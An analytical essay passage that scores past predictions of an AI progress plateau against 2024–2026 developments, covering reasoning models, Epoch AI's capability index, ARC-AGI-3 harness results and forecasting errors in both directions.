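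There is a good case for calling this a new paradigm. Pretraining teaches a model to predict existing text, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution that nobody has written down. The benefits also don't show up in pretraining loss. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI lists this among the limits of its perplexity measure, since a chain of thought makes a model more capable without lowering perplexity.

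But reasoning models can also be seen as an extension of scaling. They were Transformers pretrained on text, like the models before them. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT, and researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps, called a chain of thought. Earlier scaling had also made this technique worthwhile; Pachocki says GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model that could use a chain of thought productively. Developers then improved reasoning models partly by using more computation.

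It seems most accurate to say that developers changed their methods in 2024 and then scaled the new ones. Whether the change was big enough to be a new paradigm is a matter of definition, but it makes a surprising difference to the scores:

| Forecast | Score if reasoning models are a new paradigm | Score if they extend scaling |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022: text-trained models will never learn that the object moves with the table | Wrong | Wrong |
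| Marcus, March 2022: scaling alone is hitting a wall | A year or more too early, then partly right | Wrong |
| Gates, October 2023: GPT technology may have reached a plateau | Partly right about the technology, wrong about GPT-5 | Wrong |
| Marcus, March 2024: no massive advance by the end of the year | Wrong, because of o1 | Debatable |
| ARC Prize, June 2024: AGI progress has stalled and needs new ideas | Right about new ideas, but the stall was nearly over | Wrong |
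| Press reports, November 2024: pretraining is bringing smaller gains | Right about OpenAI until early 2026 | Right about OpenAI until early 2026 |

Marcus can't easily claim that both of his forecasts were right. His 2022 essay said AI needed a new idea, and his 2024 forecast was that the year would bring no massive advance. If o1 was that new idea, then 2024 did bring a massive advance. If o1 was just more scaling, his 2024 forecast looks better, because OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, but his essay looks worse.

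The press reports score the same either way because they were about one method, and OpenAI later published a measurement of it. Whether a forecast that "AI" will stall came true is much easier to dispute. These forecasts are the ones people remember, so they can't be used to estimate how often predictions of a plateau fail.

Marcus credits symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, with much of the recent improvement. They probably help, but they can't explain why OpenAI's models became better at predicting text in 2026, because prediction loss measures the pretrained model without tools.

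### A steady trend and changing methods

Epoch AI first dated the acceleration in its index by fitting a line with a single bend, which fell in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Growth after the bend was about 90 percent faster, at 15 points a year compared with roughly 8 before (Epoch AI). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then compared several kinds of curve and found that two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, generally predicted later results best. In the latest version, reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

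The two lines also imply a one-off jump. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line starts at 137.3, while the other line is at about 132.6. A single bent line can't include a jump, so the fit may have compensated by bending the line too early. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its method handles only one breakpoint and that real accelerations may be more gradual.

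The jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts counted a jump as a discontinuity only if it equaled at least ten years of progress, so reasoning models fell far short of that. The faster growth that followed mattered more. If models without reasoning had kept improving by 6.4 points a year after February 2025, the index would still not have plateaued, but it would have been at about 145 in September 2026 instead of 167.

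Growth has been fairly steady since then, at 14 to 16 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page later showed a best score of 173, above the 170 that the trend implied for the end of 2026 but within the 90 percent range of 166 to 176.

The trend stayed steady despite a large change in methods. Until early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed, and the company relied on post-training. Loss then began to fall seven times as fast, but the index did not start rising faster. Gains from pretraining may have arrived as gains from reasoning became harder to find.

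Popst argues in a forum comment that the acceleration from reasoning could be temporary, because companies began scaling the new methods from a very low starting point. If a company spends 100 units on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, multiplying its reinforcement learning spending by ten raises the total by only 9 percent. A second tenfold increase raises the total by 82 percent, and a third multiplies it by 5.5.

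Extending the trend in Epoch AI's index would have given a better forecast than reasoning that pretraining had stalled. Between GPT-4 and o1, the best score rose by about 9.3 points a year, and continuing that line from December 2024 gives 159 for September 2026. That is 8 points too low, compared with 24 for a forecast of no progress. The comparison relies on hindsight, though, because Epoch AI had not yet published the index in 2024.

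The index may also look steady because of how it works. *General capability* compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A constant 15 points a year therefore needn't mean constant progress. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration may be less general than it looks, because the three measures that showed it focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

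Finally, public models may lag behind what companies have built. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Globaia says METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate has hardly changed.

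### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize, designed the prize's first puzzles in 2019 to require more than scaling up models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Memorising text shouldn't help much. GPT-3 scored 0 percent and GPT-4o about 5 percent. Then, in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with about 170 times as much computation.

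Chollet concluded that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced this result, and that further progress depended on new ideas. The first score, 76 percent, supports him, but the rise to 88 percent shows that more computing power also helped once the new idea was in place.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan moves, and fewer actions earn a higher score. People can solve every game. The best AI model at launch scored 0.50 percent, according to results the ARC Prize Foundation revised in April. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9 percent with another.

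The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra's lower score is the fair one to compare with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, because both come from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Sol scored 7.8 percent.

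Memory therefore explains some of Astra's best score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that similar settings could triple GPT-5.6's score without a new model. Astra's memory features also reduced its need for extra reasoning. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 percent at its low reasoning setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum. With its memory features, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning setting, and those runs cost less.

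The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent must come mostly from the model itself. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but hasn't said how much each contributed. ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote unusually compact notes in a shorthand it made up to record rules and plan moves. Marcus could reasonably call that symbolic reasoning, but it is weaker support for his view that developers need to add symbolic methods, because nobody built the shorthand into the model.

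ARC Prize, which made the test, had expected AI to need more actions than people even when it solved a game. Using its own memory features, Astra took fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It says the result is not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

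The leap was large partly because of how the test is designed. ARC Prize builds each version to measure what current models still can't do, so scores start near zero and can rise a long way. On the Epoch index, the best score rose from 159 to 167 between March and September 2026, close to the usual rate.

### Errors in both directions

Many people who weren't predicting a plateau also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about future benchmark results. The experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved that score in July 2025. Across four benchmark questions, including this one, the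 experts gave the actual results an average probability of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters about 10 percent.

Other forecasters expected too much progress. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. The project expected AI to fix 85 percent of the software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but in August the best models scored about 75 percent. In early 2026 the project reviewed its forecasts and found that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace.

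Mowshowitz argues that METR's findings at Anthropic now put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That's hard to establish, because the two figures measure different things. In the scenario, AI sped up one company's research into better methods by 50 percent in early 2026, while METR's figure is a doubling in the pace of capability growth from all causes. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. If AI's share is 60 percent, AI alone has made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is close to the scenario's figure for several months earlier.

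Better pretraining doesn't always make a model more useful. In December 2026, Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. Its pretraining loss is much lower than GPT-5.2's, but he found it a step backwards in many kinds of everyday use and kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5.
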